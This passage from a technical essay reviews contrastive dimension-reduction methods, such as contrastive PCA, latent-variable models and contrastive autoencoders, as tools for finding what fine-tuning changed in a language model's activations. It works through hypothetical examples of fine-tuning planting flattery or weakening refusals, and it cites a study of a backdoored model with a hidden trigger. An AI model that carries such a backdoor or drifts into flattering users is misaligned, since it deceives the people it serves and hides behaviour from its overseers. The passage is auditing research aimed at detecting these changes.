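p(X | W, σ²) / p(Y | W, σ²)^γ

where X is all the target data, Y is all the background data, and γ controls how much the background counts. At γ = 0, this is probabilistic PCA on the target.

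The exact solution for W consists of the top eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y, each rescaled, where α = γm/n for n target points and m background points. As in the cLVM, W is determined only up to a rotation of its columns. PCPCA therefore finds the same subspace as cPCA at that value of α, and the two methods coincide as σ² goes to zero. But the formula requires γ < n/m, so α must be less than 1.

Li and colleagues consider the narrower range an advantage because it makes γ easier to tune. On the mouse proteins, PCPCA still separated the two groups almost as well as cPCA did. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The best scores were 0.404 for PCPCA and 0.425 for cPCA.

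Requiring α to be below 1 could be a serious handicap with activations. In the three-direction example, B overtakes A only when α is above about 0.97, so PCPCA would need an α between about 0.97 and 1. An α below 1 also offers little protection against sampling error in the largest directions, which matters most in layers that one old direction dominates, like those in the middle of Pythia-160M.

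Near that limit, the fitted model also describes the target poorly. At α = 0.98, with one component, the formula gives B a variance of about 251, although B's actual variance in the target is 6. The objective improves when the model describes the background badly, so the model's estimates needn't match either dataset.

PCPCA's most useful addition is a measure of uncertainty. The ratio isn't a true likelihood, so standard Bayesian methods don't apply. Li and colleagues instead use a Gibbs posterior, which gives more weight to values of W that score well on the objective. They tested it on simulated data in which the target had two subgroups. The plausible directions pointed almost anywhere with 30 samples in each condition, but clustered tightly around the line between the subgroups with 300. cPCA returns a direction regardless of sample size, so a researcher studying a fine-tuned model could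 use the Gibbs posterior to check whether they had collected enough activations to trust it.

"Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis" also tests both methods on the mouse data with added noise, and finds that PCPCA does better than cPCA at high noise levels. But for both methods, it picks the γ with the highest silhouette score. Computing that score requires knowing which mice had Down syndrome, so someone searching for an unknown change couldn't choose γ this way.

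### One decoder, two codes

Linear models assume that a factor always shifts the data in the same direction, an assumption autoencoders don't make. In an autoencoder, one neural network (the encoder) compresses each data point into a short code, and a second (the decoder) is trained to rebuild the point from that code. A variational autoencoder assigns each point a distribution over codes, and its training loss penalizes distributions that are far from a standard normal.

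*Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features* (Abid and Zou, 2019) uses two encoders, one producing a shared code and the other a salient code, and a single decoder. The decoder receives both codes for a target point, but for a background point it receives the shared code and zeros in place of the salient one. The training objective is the reconstruction quality on both datasets minus penalties on the codes. Because the decoder has to reconstruct background points from the shared code alone, it learns to get common structure from that code, which leaves the salient code free to represent structure found only in the target data. An extra term discourages the two codes from carrying the same information.

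The main experiment reused the digits-on-grass test from the cPCA work, with twos added to the zeros and ones. The grass had twice the amplitude of the digits. Abid and Zou compared a contrastive autoencoder, which had two shared and two salient dimensions, with an ordinary variational autoencoder that had two dimensions and was trained only on the target data. They used the silhouette score to measure how well each model's codes grouped the images by digit. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.009, or essentially no grouping, and the contrastive one scored 0.337. On the leukaemia cells, grouped by whether they came from before or after the transplant, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.012 and the contrastive one 0.227. Ten trials on each dataset showed the same pattern. Giving the ordinary autoencoder four dimensions on the digits, to match the contrastive one's total, didn't help.

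This is good evidence that the background dataset helps, but not that the neural network helps. Li and colleagues report silhouette scores of 0.20 for cPCA and 0.23 for PCPCA on their version of the leukaemia data. PCPCA scored 0.33 on images of zeros and ones over grass. These linear methods did about as well as the neural network, though the comparison is rough because the teams prepared their data differently. Hawke and colleagues ran six methods, linear and nonlinear, on 5,000 images of zeros and ones over grass, and all six separated the digits reasonably well.

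Abid and Zou also found that adding random noise to the background photographs barely hurt the results, even when the noise hid the grass completely. Adding shared dimensions tended to help, while adding salient ones made little difference. When the target was photographs of celebrities in caps and the background was photographs of other celebrities, the salient code captured the cap's colour and position but also some facial features. They suggest that the relevant and irrelevant factors may be correlated in complicated ways.

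Severson and colleagues independently proposed a contrastive autoencoder that adds the outputs of two decoders, one for shared factors and one for salient factors, so a salient factor contributes the same amount whatever the shared factors are. Abid and Zou's single decoder allows the two kinds of factor to interact. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to refuse certain requests, and refusal changed the activations differently in English and Chinese. The single decoder could represent this with one salient factor, while the additive model might need two.

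Adding the outputs lets us read off the salient contribution directly. *CASL-VAE* (Chintapalli, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, 2026) returns to addition for this reason in a model of brain measurements from patients and healthy people. It also splits the salient factors into a discrete subtype and continuous variation within it, because people with the same diagnosis can have different underlying diseases. With activations, the subtypes might be distinct behaviours that one round of fine-tuning introduced, such as refusing some requests and flattering the user on others. The drawback is complexity, since the training objective has four extra penalties, each with its own weight to set.

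Abid and Zou's model, like any autoencoder of this kind, has no separate mean for each dataset, so a large mean shift could take up part of the salient code and leave less room for subtler changes. Centring each set of activations beforehand would avoid this, but the researcher would then have to examine the mean shift separately.

### Gene counts, and cells that didn't change

contrastiveVI applies the single-decoder design to the activity of genes in individual cells. The data are counts, many of them zero, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. According to scvi-tools' *contrastiveVI*, the documentation for a software version, the decoder outputs the parameters of a zero-inflated negative binomial distribution, which describes counts with many zeros. It also takes into account the total count for each cell and which batch the cell came from. As before, the salient code is zero for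 background cells. Activations are continuous and can be negative, so this distribution would be wrong for them. Replacing it with a normal distribution would give something very close to Abid and Zou's model.

The documentation also warns that the model may fail to separate important variation in the target if the background also contains it. In fine-tuning, this could include any behaviour that the network already had and that training only made more common.

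A follow-up, *Modeling variable guide efficiency in pooled CRISPR screens with ContrastiveVI+* (Weinberger, Conrad and Ashuach, 2024), addresses two problems that probably also arise with fine-tuned models. It studies experiments that try to switch off a different gene in each group of cells. Standard cLVMs assume the same distribution of salient factors for all the altered cells, which pulls small effects towards the common average. They also assume that every cell in the target changed, but the gene editing fails in some cells, which then behave like the background.

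Fine-tuning probably leaves many of a model's activations almost unchanged. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may process a soup recipe almost exactly as before, so those activations would belong with the background even though they are in the target dataset. ContrastiveVI+ addresses the same problem in gene-editing experiments by giving each target cell a yes-or-no variable for whether it changed and inferring its value from the data. It also gives each edited gene its own average in the space of salient factors.

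Weinberger and colleagues tested this on human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had targeted 25 genes. Both versions found one cluster for four genes in the same signalling pathway, another for a gene further down that pathway, and a third that mixed all kinds of cells, including untouched controls. Only the new version found clusters for *SMAD4*, *BRD4* and *STAT2*. It classified the cells in the mixed cluster as unchanged.

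The yes-or-no variable would apply directly to activations, where it would mark the tokens that fine-tuning did not affect. The separate averages are harder to transfer, because they require knowing which gene the experimenters targeted in each cell. A researcher with a single fine-tuned model has no such label, but one with several fine-tuned copies of the same base model could label each activation by the copy it came from.

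### Has anyone tried this on two versions of a model?

A brief arXiv search found no study that fits a cLVM or a contrastive autoencoder to activations from a base model and its fine-tuned version. The closest result was *SAGE* (2026), which trains encoders to split a frozen vision model's internal representations into common and salient factors. But it contrasts two sets of images inside one network, so its salient factors describe the images rather than a change in the network. The search also found other ways to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) contrasts the two models' output probabilities.

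One possible reason for the gap is that cLVMs suit unpaired data, such as measurements from patients with no healthy version of the same person to compare against. Chintapalli and colleagues even use their model to generate a healthy version of a patient's brain measurements. Model comparison mostly doesn't have this problem, because a fine-tuned model's activations can readily be paired with the base model's activations on the same input.

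Pairing would also make the linear model much easier to fit. If fine-tuning changed neither S nor the values of the shared factors z on each token, subtracting the base activation from the fine-tuned one on the same token cancels Sz exactly and leaves Wt, the mean shift and some noise. Probabilistic PCA on these differences would then recover the directions in W without fitting S or choosing a number of shared factors.

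## Do two versions of a language model meet the methods' assumptions?

Contrastive PCA and cLVMs both assume that the target contains the background's structure plus something extra, and that each coordinate measures the same thing in both datasets. Gene data meet the second assumption automatically, because the column for a gene holds that gene's activity in every patient. Two language models meet it only if they share training history, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do. The first assumption is harder to meet, because besides adding structure, fine-tuning can weaken a feature, change its direction, or shift every activation by the same amount.

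### Three ways to set up the comparison

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on customer-service conversations and then suspects that it flatters people who share their own writing. Call the prompts that share writing "suspect" and all the others "ordinary". The developer could use cPCA in three ways:

- Compare the models. The target is the fine-tuned model's activations and the background is the base model's, on the same prompts. This shows what varies more since fine-tuning.
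- Compare the prompts. Both datasets come from the fine-tuned model, with suspect prompts as the target and ordinary prompts as the background. This shows what varies more among suspect prompts, whether or not fine-tuning put it there.
- Compare the changes. The developer subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on each token, which gives a paired difference. The target is the differences on suspect prompts and the background is the differences on ordinary ones. This shows what fine-tuning changed on suspect prompts in particular.

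Say the activations vary along three directions. The first tracks the topic of the user's writing, with a variance of 20 on suspect prompts and 1 on ordinary ones, in both models. The second tracks a customer-service tone, and fine-tuning raised its variance from 1 to 8 on all prompts. The third tracks flattery, with a variance of 6 in the fine-tuned model on suspect prompts and 1 everywhere else. If the added variation is uncorrelated with the old, the scores at α = 1 are:

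| Direction | Compare the models (suspect prompts) | Compare the prompts | Compare the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Tone | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only the comparison of changes ranks flattery first. It also requires the most, because the developer needs both models and a good guess about which prompts are suspect. Nobody has such a guess for a hidden trigger. Comparing the models requires no such guess, but it returns everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or not.

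In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests with their base versions, running both on the same 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, matched for length. They then applied cPCA with α = 100, which they chose from eight values because it best helped a classifier tell harmful prompts from benign ones. They were therefore looking for a distinction they had already specified.

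In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues varied both the model and the text. They studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To track it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They looked for features that changed both when they swapped in the backdoored model and when they added the backdoor text. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. Many features that fire on the backdoor text still stood out, although steering with them did not produce the backdoor behaviour. Comparing prompts within one model can also pick out such features, because unusual text produces unusual activations in any model.

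The rest of this discussion concerns the comparison of models, which is the closest match to what cPCA and cLVMs were built for.

### Why the coordinates match

Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of the base model, so at first the 300th coordinate of an activation holds the same quantity in both models. Training then changes the weights a little at a time, and if the total change is small, that coordinate still holds roughly the same quantity at the end.

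Two networks trained from different random weights have no such link between their coordinates. If we shuffle the order of a trained network's 768 coordinates and reorder its weights to match, it will write exactly the same text as before, but subtracting the old covariance matrix from the new one would show large changes. Training doesn't favor any particular order, so separately trained networks end up with unrelated ones. If their activations have different numbers of coordinates, the matrices can't be subtracted at all.

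Lee and colleagues therefore needed a matching base model for every chatbot they analysed with cPCA. To compare Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, they switched to centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same pairs of prompts as similar. Scores across all four families were far higher than when the researchers shuffled the prompts. But these scores describe relations among prompts and don't identify a direction that exists in both models.

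The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning gives some indication of how much the coordinates change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, it was 0.996 or higher at layer 7 of 26 and between 0.960 and 0.980 at layer 22.

These figures could hide large changes, because cosine similarity includes the mean, which contrastive methods subtract. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common mean of length 10 and an individual part of length 2, at right angles to the mean. If fine-tuning kept the mean but replaced each individual part with one of the same length, at right angles to both the old part and the mean, the cosine similarity would still be 100/104, or about 0.96. There is some reason for concern, because when the late-layer activations in the same study were passed through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the feature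 values before and after fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.557 on one task.

A better test is to take a direction that represents a known property in the original model and check whether it still represents that property after fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, to recognise harmful requests in a safety-trained model. It then freezes the probe and applies it to copies of that model that were trained further on harmless data. At the request itself, the probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. At the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts its reply, the separation changed, and it shrank most in the copies that had become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

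So the coordinates seem comparable at the request, at least along this direction. At the last token, the feature may have weakened or changed direction, and a frozen probe can't distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues took their activations from the last token, where one would expect to find changes in refusal but where directions from the original model are least certain to have kept their meaning.

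How similar the two models' activations are also depends on the training data. Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, took models that already followed English instructions and trained them further on other languages. The activations stayed close to the earlier model's when the new instructions resembled the old ones, but otherwise they moved away and the model's English got worse. For one Mistral model, the average score on English tests fell from 0.449 to 0.332. The evidence on activations comes partly from two-dimensional maps, which distort distances, so it doesn't show how far the coordinates moved.

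### A shift common to every prompt

Even when the coordinates are comparable, the two methods miss some kinds of change. The arguments below use algebra based on the methods' definitions, with invented numbers, and no experiment has confirmed them on real models.

cPCA, as we saw, misses a shift that moves every activation by the same amount, and simple shifts like this do occur in fine-tuned models. It still returns a component, though. Centring makes C_X equal to C_Y, so cPCA works on the matrix (1 − α)C_Y. If α is below 1, the top component is the old direction with the most variance, and if α is above 1, it is the direction in which the base model varies least. Neither has anything to do with the change.

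A cLVM's salient factors don't capture the shift either, so a user also has to check the difference between the cLVM's two means, μ_x − μ_y.

These methods miss a shift entirely only if all prompts share it. If a fraction p of the prompts shifts by a distance a, and the base model didn't already separate those prompts along that direction, the shift adds a variance of p(1 − p)a². With a = 4, the added variance is 4 if half the prompts shift, but only about 0.16 if one in a hundred does. Lee and colleagues' equal mix of harmful and benign prompts is therefore the best mix for finding a shift that affects only harmful ones. With harmful prompts alone, the same shift would be constant and the methods would miss it.

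A variance method can also find changes that a comparison of means would miss. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (Wang, Bhate and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction of gene activity along which cells from late-stage lung tumours vary more than cells from early-stage ones, with no significant difference in the average. So it makes sense to calculate the difference in means separately, which takes almost no compute, and to run cPCA to look for other changes.

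### What the methods lose by ignoring pairs

When both models read the same text, each fine-tuned activation x has a partner y from the base model. Write x = y + δ, where δ is the paired difference. The covariance matrices then satisfy

C_X − C_Y = C_δ + C_yδ + C_δy

where C_δ is the covariance of the changes, C_yδ records how the base activations and the changes vary together, and C_δy is its transpose. The earlier argument for α = 1 assumed that the new signal is uncorrelated with the old structure, which makes both cross terms zero. For measurements of a tumour and a healthy person's tissue, that may be reasonable. In a fine-tuned model, slightly different weights compute δ from the same text as y, so some correlation is likely.

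Even a small correlation between y and δ can make the cross terms larger than C_δ. If the base activations have a standard deviation of 10 in some direction and the changes have a standard deviation of 1, C_δ contributes 1 to the difference in variance and the cross terms contribute 20 times the correlation. The cross terms are therefore larger in magnitude than C_δ when the correlation is above 0.05 or below −0.05. At a correlation of −0.3, the difference is 1 − 6 = −5, so the variance falls even though fine-tuning has added something in that direction.

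The problem gets worse as the update gets smaller. Making δ ten times smaller divides C_δ by 100 but the cross terms by only 10. Suppose fine-tuning stretches an old feature by 5%, raising its variance from 100 to 110.25. The cross terms account for 10 of that gain, and the changes themselves for 0.25. The gain is real, and a researcher looking for amplified features would want to find it. But its size depends on how strong the old feature was, so cPCA at α = 1 would rank a slight stretch of a strong old feature above a new feature with a variance of 5. At α = 2 the stretched feature scores about −90 and drops off the top of the list.

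Pairing does reduce cPCA's sampling error, without any change to the algorithm. In the earlier example, with 1,000 independent points in each dataset, sampling error put the high-variance direction A ahead of B about one time in three at α = 1. If both models read the same text, the choice of text affects both in similar ways, so most of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.99 between the two models' values along A, the standard error of A's variance gap falls from about 6 to about 0.9, and A would overtake B less than once in a thousand times. This weakens one of the main reasons for setting α above 1, so someone comparing two models on the same text should probably include values of α close to 1.

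Severson and colleagues contrast their cLVM with canonical correlation analysis, an older method that, unlike the cLVM, requires paired measurements. It finds directions in which the pairs are correlated, so it would mostly show what fine-tuning preserved.

### Features that shrink

A developer may worry more about what fine-tuning removed than about what it added. Further training on harmless data can weaken refusals. The variance along a refusal direction might fall, for example, from 6 in the base model to 1 in the fine-tuned one.

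A cLVM can't represent a drop in variance from background to target. Its target covariance is the background covariance plus WWᵀ, and the variance WWᵀ adds along any direction v is the squared length of Wᵀv, which is never negative. If the datasets are the same size and the model has enough shared factors, its best fit gives the direction a variance of 3.5 in both datasets, so the fit shows no change.

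cPCA does register the loss, in a place where few users look. At α = 1 the direction scores −5, at the bottom of the list, and the standard algorithm returns only the top components. Raising α hides it even there. At α = 2 it scores −11, while an old direction whose variance stayed at 100 scores −100, the false signal that de Oliveira and colleagues warn about. If the user swaps the datasets, the refusal direction's score rises to 4 and the old direction's stays at −100. A cLVM also needs the swap, with the base model as its target. A developer who doesn't know whether to look for gains or losses has to fit both methods twice.

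Wang and colleagues' method avoids the swap by describing every dataset with one common set of directions. Each direction has a separate weight in each dataset, so its weight can go up or down from one dataset to another. Like the others, the method doesn't need pairs and ignores the mean.

PCA on the paired differences would find both gains and losses in a feature's variance, but would not distinguish them. If fine-tuning only rescales a feature, δ has a variance of about 2.1 whether the feature's variance falls from 6 to 1 or rises from 1 to 6. The correlation between δ and y would distinguish the two cases, since it is negative for a loss.

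### Features that turn

Fine-tuning might also change a feature's direction without changing its strength. In that case cPCA can be badly misleading, as a two-dimensional example shows.

Suppose the feature has variance s² and lies at angle 0° in the base model and at angle θ in the fine-tuned model. Its variance along a direction at angle φ is s²cos²φ before fine-tuning and s²cos²(φ − θ) after. At α = 1 the score is the difference:

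s²[cos²(φ − θ) − cos²φ] = s² sin θ sin(2φ − θ)

The score is highest when 2φ − θ = 90°, which means φ = 45° + θ/2. The feature's new direction is θ, so cPCA misses it by 45° − θ/2. If the feature turned by 10°, the top component is at 50°, which is 40° from the feature's new direction. The error approaches 45° as the turn gets smaller. Noise that is equal in every direction cancels in the subtraction.

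The top score is s² sin θ, which can be large. With a variance of 100, a turn of 10° gives a score of about 17. A turn of only 3° gives about 5.2, enough to outrank direction B, whose variance grew sixfold. In a layer that one old direction dominates, a tiny rotation of that direction could therefore rank first. A pure rotation also produces a loss of exactly the same size as the gain, with a lowest score of −s² sin θ at right angles to the top component. This matching loss is a clue to the rotation, but someone who prints only the top two components won't see it.

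A higher α doesn't fix this. As α grows, the top component approaches a right angle to the feature's old direction. For the 10° turn, the angle between them is about 81° when α = 2 and almost exactly 90° when α = 100, which puts the component 80° from the feature's new direction. The component then reasonably shows where the fine-tuned model varies and the base model didn't, but it is a poor guide to the feature itself. Deleting the α = 1 component from the fine-tuned model's activations would remove about 59% of the feature's variance, compared with about 3% for the α = 100 component.

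A cLVM's salient direction is closer to the new direction, but the fit misrepresents the change. For the same 10° turn, with a noise variance of 1 in every direction, the best fit with one shared and one salient factor puts the salient direction at about 12.5°, which is 2.5° off (roughly 11° off with a noise variance of 10). But this fit splits the single feature into a shared factor and a salient factor, each with a variance of roughly 65 to 70. A user would conclude that fine-tuning had added a strong new feature beside an old one, when it had only turned the existing feature slightly.

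Some methods are designed to treat a rotation as new structure. Hawke and colleagues describe a procedure for counting the dimensions found only in the target. It measures the angles between the main subspaces of the two datasets and counts a dimension as new if the cosine of its angle is below 1 − ε, where the user picks ε. The cosine of 10° is 0.985, so our feature counts as new at ε = 0.01 and as old at ε = 0.05.

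The difference between each pair of activations lies along the line from the feature's old position to its new one. PCA on these differences finds that line, which is at 95° in this example and always exactly 45° from the direction cPCA finds at α = 1. The line shows how the feature moved, so the researcher has to add the movement to the old direction to find where the feature is now.

In practice, fine-tuning does seem to change the directions of features. *Least but not Last* (2026) passes a fixed sample of pretraining data through a network before and after fine-tuning and expresses the new outputs in the coordinate system of the old ones. This separates changes in each principal direction's strength from changes in its orientation, and both occur. Both changes were larger when all the weights were fine-tuned than when only the middle-ranked components of the weight matrices were.

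Bricken and colleagues warn that the entire representation might drift during fine-tuning, rotating without any important change in what the model does. If later layers adjusted to the rotation, the model could behave exactly as before while cPCA showed large changes. A researcher with paired activations could first find the rotation that best maps the base activations onto the fine-tuned ones and undo it, but this would also hide a rotation that did change behaviour.

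The table shows each method's result for one change at a time, with the fine-tuned model as the target. The last column is for PCA on the paired differences, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses after subtracting their mean.

| Change | cPCA | cLVM | PCA on centred paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature, uncorrelated with the old ones | High score, if α is suitable | Salient factor | The new direction |
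| Amplified feature | Positive score only if the variance grew by a factor greater than α | Salient factor, or lost among the shared factors | The feature's direction, with δ and y positively correlated |
| Suppressed feature | Negative score; reaches the top only if the user swaps the datasets | Nothing, unless the user swaps the datasets | The feature's direction, with δ and y negatively correlated |
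| Feature rotated by θ | At α = 1, a direction 45° − θ/2 from the new one, with an equal and opposite loss | Salient factor near the new direction, as though the feature were new | The direction of movement, nearly at right angles to the feature if θ is small |
| Constant shift | An unrelated direction, or nothing at α = 1 | Nothing in the salient factors; the shift is μ_x − μ_y | Nothing; the shift is the mean that was subtracted |

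## When do the methods give wrong answers, and can the user tell?

Even when fine-tuning makes the kind of change these methods can detect, a researcher can get a wrong answer by using too few prompts, a poor background dataset or the wrong settings. The software draws a plot whether or not the answer is right. Most of these failures leave signs the user can check for, but the researchers who devised the published tests tried them on data from cells, medical sensors and photographs, not on activations.

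### A thousand prompts in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher records one background activation from the base model for each of 1,000 prompts, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. After centring, the 1,000 points sum to zero, so they span at most 999 dimensions. (In general, the covariance matrix of n centred points has rank at most n − 1.) The measured background variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 3,097 dimensions, although the base model's activations may well vary there on other prompts.

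A very large α confines cPCA to directions in which the background doesn't vary, so here it makes cPCA choose directions in the empty dimensions. The ratio methods would have to divide by zero there. Tu and colleagues give an algorithm that saves time and memory when the data have more coordinates than samples, but it doesn't recover the missing variances.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, both models' activations have a true variance of 1 in every direction, and the two datasets use different prompts. By a standard formula for random matrices, the top component at very large α has a measured target variance of about 7.6 and a measured background variance of 0. Sampling error alone makes this component look like a strong new feature.

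Running both models on the same prompts, as Lee and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts and α = 100, prevents this illusion. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the two datasets are identical, the target has no variance in the empty dimensions either, and the plot collapses to a point. If fine-tuning did change something, all the target variance in the empty dimensions comes from the paired differences. The change is then real on those prompts, but the direction may not be new, because the base model could vary along it on other prompts.

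Statisticians often repair a covariance matrix like this by shrinkage, which mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix so that every direction has some variance. The repaired background is (1 − s)C_Y + smI, where m is the average variance and s, between 0 and 1, controls the mixing. This fixes the problem for the ratio methods, where it works like the constant δ. It barely helps cPCA, where the identity term lowers every direction's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking, so the only effect is to replace α with (1 − s)α.

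cPCA works better if the researcher first reduces the dimension by running PCA on the pooled data and keeping the top k components. But k has to be far below the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 500 dimensions that all have a true variance of 1, the lowest measured variance in any direction is only about 0.09. With 50 dimensions, it is about 0.6. PCA also removes low-variance directions, and direction C in the earlier three-direction example would be among the first it discards.

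Recording every token instead of one per prompt gives many more data points, but they aren't independent. For example, the 65,705 Pythia activations came from 88 articles, so any estimate of the variance between topics is based on 88 examples.

A researcher can detect this failure, whatever its cause, by finding the components on some prompts and measuring both variances on held-out prompts. In the example where nothing changed, the 7.6 and the 0 would both come out close to 1. The test needs no labels, and its only drawback is that it leaves fewer prompts for finding the components.

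### A background with structure of its own

cPCA can also return the wrong direction when the background has structure that the target lacks. The base model usually has little such structure, but the extra background suggested earlier, a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text, would have some. Suppose, in two dimensions, that flattery adds a variance of 5 to the target along one direction, and that fine-tuning on recipes adds a variance of 10 to the background along a direction 45° away. At α = 1, cPCA returns a direction 32° from flattery, because the penalty on the recipe direction tilts the result away from it. As α increases, the error grows towards 45°.

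In *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, Park, Sun and colleagues say that no established criterion existed for choosing a background, and they propose a test called BasCoD. Hawke and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that the test models each dataset as a combination of factors it shares with the others, factors of its own, and noise. A valid background has only shared factors, so all of its directions should lie inside the subspace that the target uses. This is the test's null hypothesis.

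BasCoD tests whether a candidate background dataset's factor directions lie inside the target's subspace. It projects each direction onto the subspace and correlates the direction with its projection. The two match only if the direction lies inside the subspace. BasCoD then applies the Fisher transformation to the correlations and combines them into a single chi-squared statistic. A small p-value means that the candidate has structure the target lacks, so the researcher should reject it. A contrastive autoencoder has no fixed factor directions, so BasCoD first approximates them by regressing the data on the model's codes.

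Park and colleagues report that the test identified suitable backgrounds across a range of single-cell datasets. For fine-tuning, however, it can accept an unsuitable background, because it checks only whether the background's directions lie inside the target's subspace. A background that already contains the new feature passes, and so does an exact copy of the target. A user whose control copy had also learned to flatter would get no warning. But if the base model itself fails the test, the user learns that fine-tuning probably removed or rotated some of its directions.

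Failing the test doesn't necessarily ruin the result either, because cPCA tolerates some mismatch. Abid and colleagues report that even photographs of bikes worked as the background in the digits-on-grass experiment. The damage depends on how much the background's own structure overlaps with the signal.

### What cPCA returns when nothing is new

cPCA always returns components, because every symmetric matrix has eigenvectors. In *Contrastive dimension reduction: when and how?* (2024), Hawke and colleagues offer a test of whether the target contains any new structure and an estimate of how many dimensions it occupies. They assume that each dataset lies, apart from noise, in a low-dimensional subspace: V_x for the target and V_y for the background. The contrastive dimension is the number of dimensions that remain after projecting V_x onto the directions at right angles to V_y. It is zero exactly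 when V_x lies inside V_y.

They compare the subspaces through principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest one between any line in V_x and any line in V_y. The next is the smallest among lines at right angles to the two already chosen, and so on. If V_x lies inside V_y, every principal angle is zero. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate how many dimensions each dataset needs, and take that many top principal components from each.
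2. Compute the principal angles between the two sets of components and record the largest.
3. Draw a new target at random from the old one, with replacement, and a new background from the two datasets pooled. The pooled background contains the target's structure by construction, so a large angle can only come from sampling.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws whose largest angle exceeds the one in the real data.

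The estimator, which is the counting procedure described earlier, counts only angles above about 26° because Hawke and colleagues set its cut-off, ε, to 0.1. If the target needs more dimensions than the background, the estimator adds the difference. The test doesn't apply in that case, since a larger subspace can't fit inside a smaller one.

Hawke and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of datasets, with 100 points in each dataset and no new dimensions in the target. The p-value averaged 0.81, correctly giving no sign of a difference, but the estimated number of new dimensions averaged 0.44 instead of zero. When the target had six new dimensions, the estimate was six every time. Results on real data were less consistent. For the leukaemia cells, one of cPCA's showcase examples, the estimate was 17 new dimensions, but the test's p-value was 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Hawke and colleagues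 suggest that the test is too cautious, and suspect that it can miss a difference when the data has curved structure. On gut cells from mice with infections, where only a nonlinear method had succeeded in earlier work, the p-value was 0.161. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that the target contains nothing new.

The estimate also depends heavily on the numbers of dimensions the user supplies in the first step. In one gene-editing dataset, Hawke and colleagues put the target at 41 dimensions and the background at 32. The difference between those two numbers accounts for nine of the 13 new dimensions they reported.

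A bigger problem for fine-tuning is that the definition would miss a feature that was merely amplified, because it depends only on which directions the target uses, not on how much it uses them. If the base model varied along a direction at all, that direction lies in V_y, and the contrastive dimension stays at zero even if the variance grew a hundredfold. In the three-direction example, taking the top two components of each dataset gives A and B both times. Every angle is zero, so the estimator finds nothing new although B grew sixfold. It detects amplification only when a direction rises into the target's top components and is not among the background's.

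If fine-tuning mostly reweights what a model already does, as measurements so far suggest, this test could easily lead a developer to stop looking when cPCA would have found the change. A large p-value is therefore no reason to skip the analysis, though a small one is useful evidence of a new or rotated direction.

### Leakage between the two codes

Training a contrastive autoencoder does not guarantee that its shared codes hold only shared structure and its salient codes only new structure. *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee, 2022) identifies two gaps in the training. First, the training ignores the salient encoder's output for background points, so that encoder can respond to old structure without penalty. Second, the training does not require the shared codes to have the same distribution in both datasets, so new structure can end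 up in them.

Their remedy adds a penalty for each gap. One penalty pushes the salient codes of background points towards zero, and the other pushes the shared codes of the two datasets towards the same distribution. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the average similarity between samples. With the right similarity function, it reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical.

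Weinberger and colleagues compared the moment-matching model with Abid and Zou's on three datasets, which covered celebrities wearing caps or glasses, leukaemia cells from before and after a transplant, and gut cells from mice with one of two infections. They trained simple classifiers on the codes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies, with Abid and Zou's model before the arrow and the moment-matching model after it.

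| What the classifier had to tell apart | Better if | Celebrities | Leukaemia | Gut cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and background, from the shared code | Low | 68% → 51% | 84% → 74% | 69% → 56% |
| Groups within the target, from the salient code | High | 75% → 87% | 88% → 95% | 83% → 95% |
| Groups within the target, from the shared code | Low | 81% → 58% | 77% → 76% | 90% → 78% |

The penalties helped on every measure, but a lot of leakage remained. In the leukaemia data, the shared code could still be used to tell whether a cell came from before or after the transplant, about as well as without the penalties. In the celebrity photographs, the salient code contained some apparently random facial features as well as the accessory.

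The first row is the most useful for studying a fine-tuned model. It requires no labelling, because the researcher already knows which model produced each activation. If a classifier can identify the fine-tuned model from its shared codes, those codes contain part of the change. For the other two rows, the researcher must know the groups in advance, which isn't possible when the change is unknown.

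Abid and Zou's model already penalises dependence between the two codes. Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Common from Salient Patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning*, warn that such a penalty can backfire, because a code that contains no information at all is perfectly independent of the other. They instead reward the two codes for carrying as much information as possible jointly. Their method also needs several altered versions of each input, such as crops of one photograph, and an activation vector has no obvious equivalent. (Paraphrases of a prompt might do.)

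### Whether the data determine the split at all

Leakage can also happen because the model is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can fit both datasets equally well but give different answers about what is shared and what is new. Collecting more data doesn't fix this.

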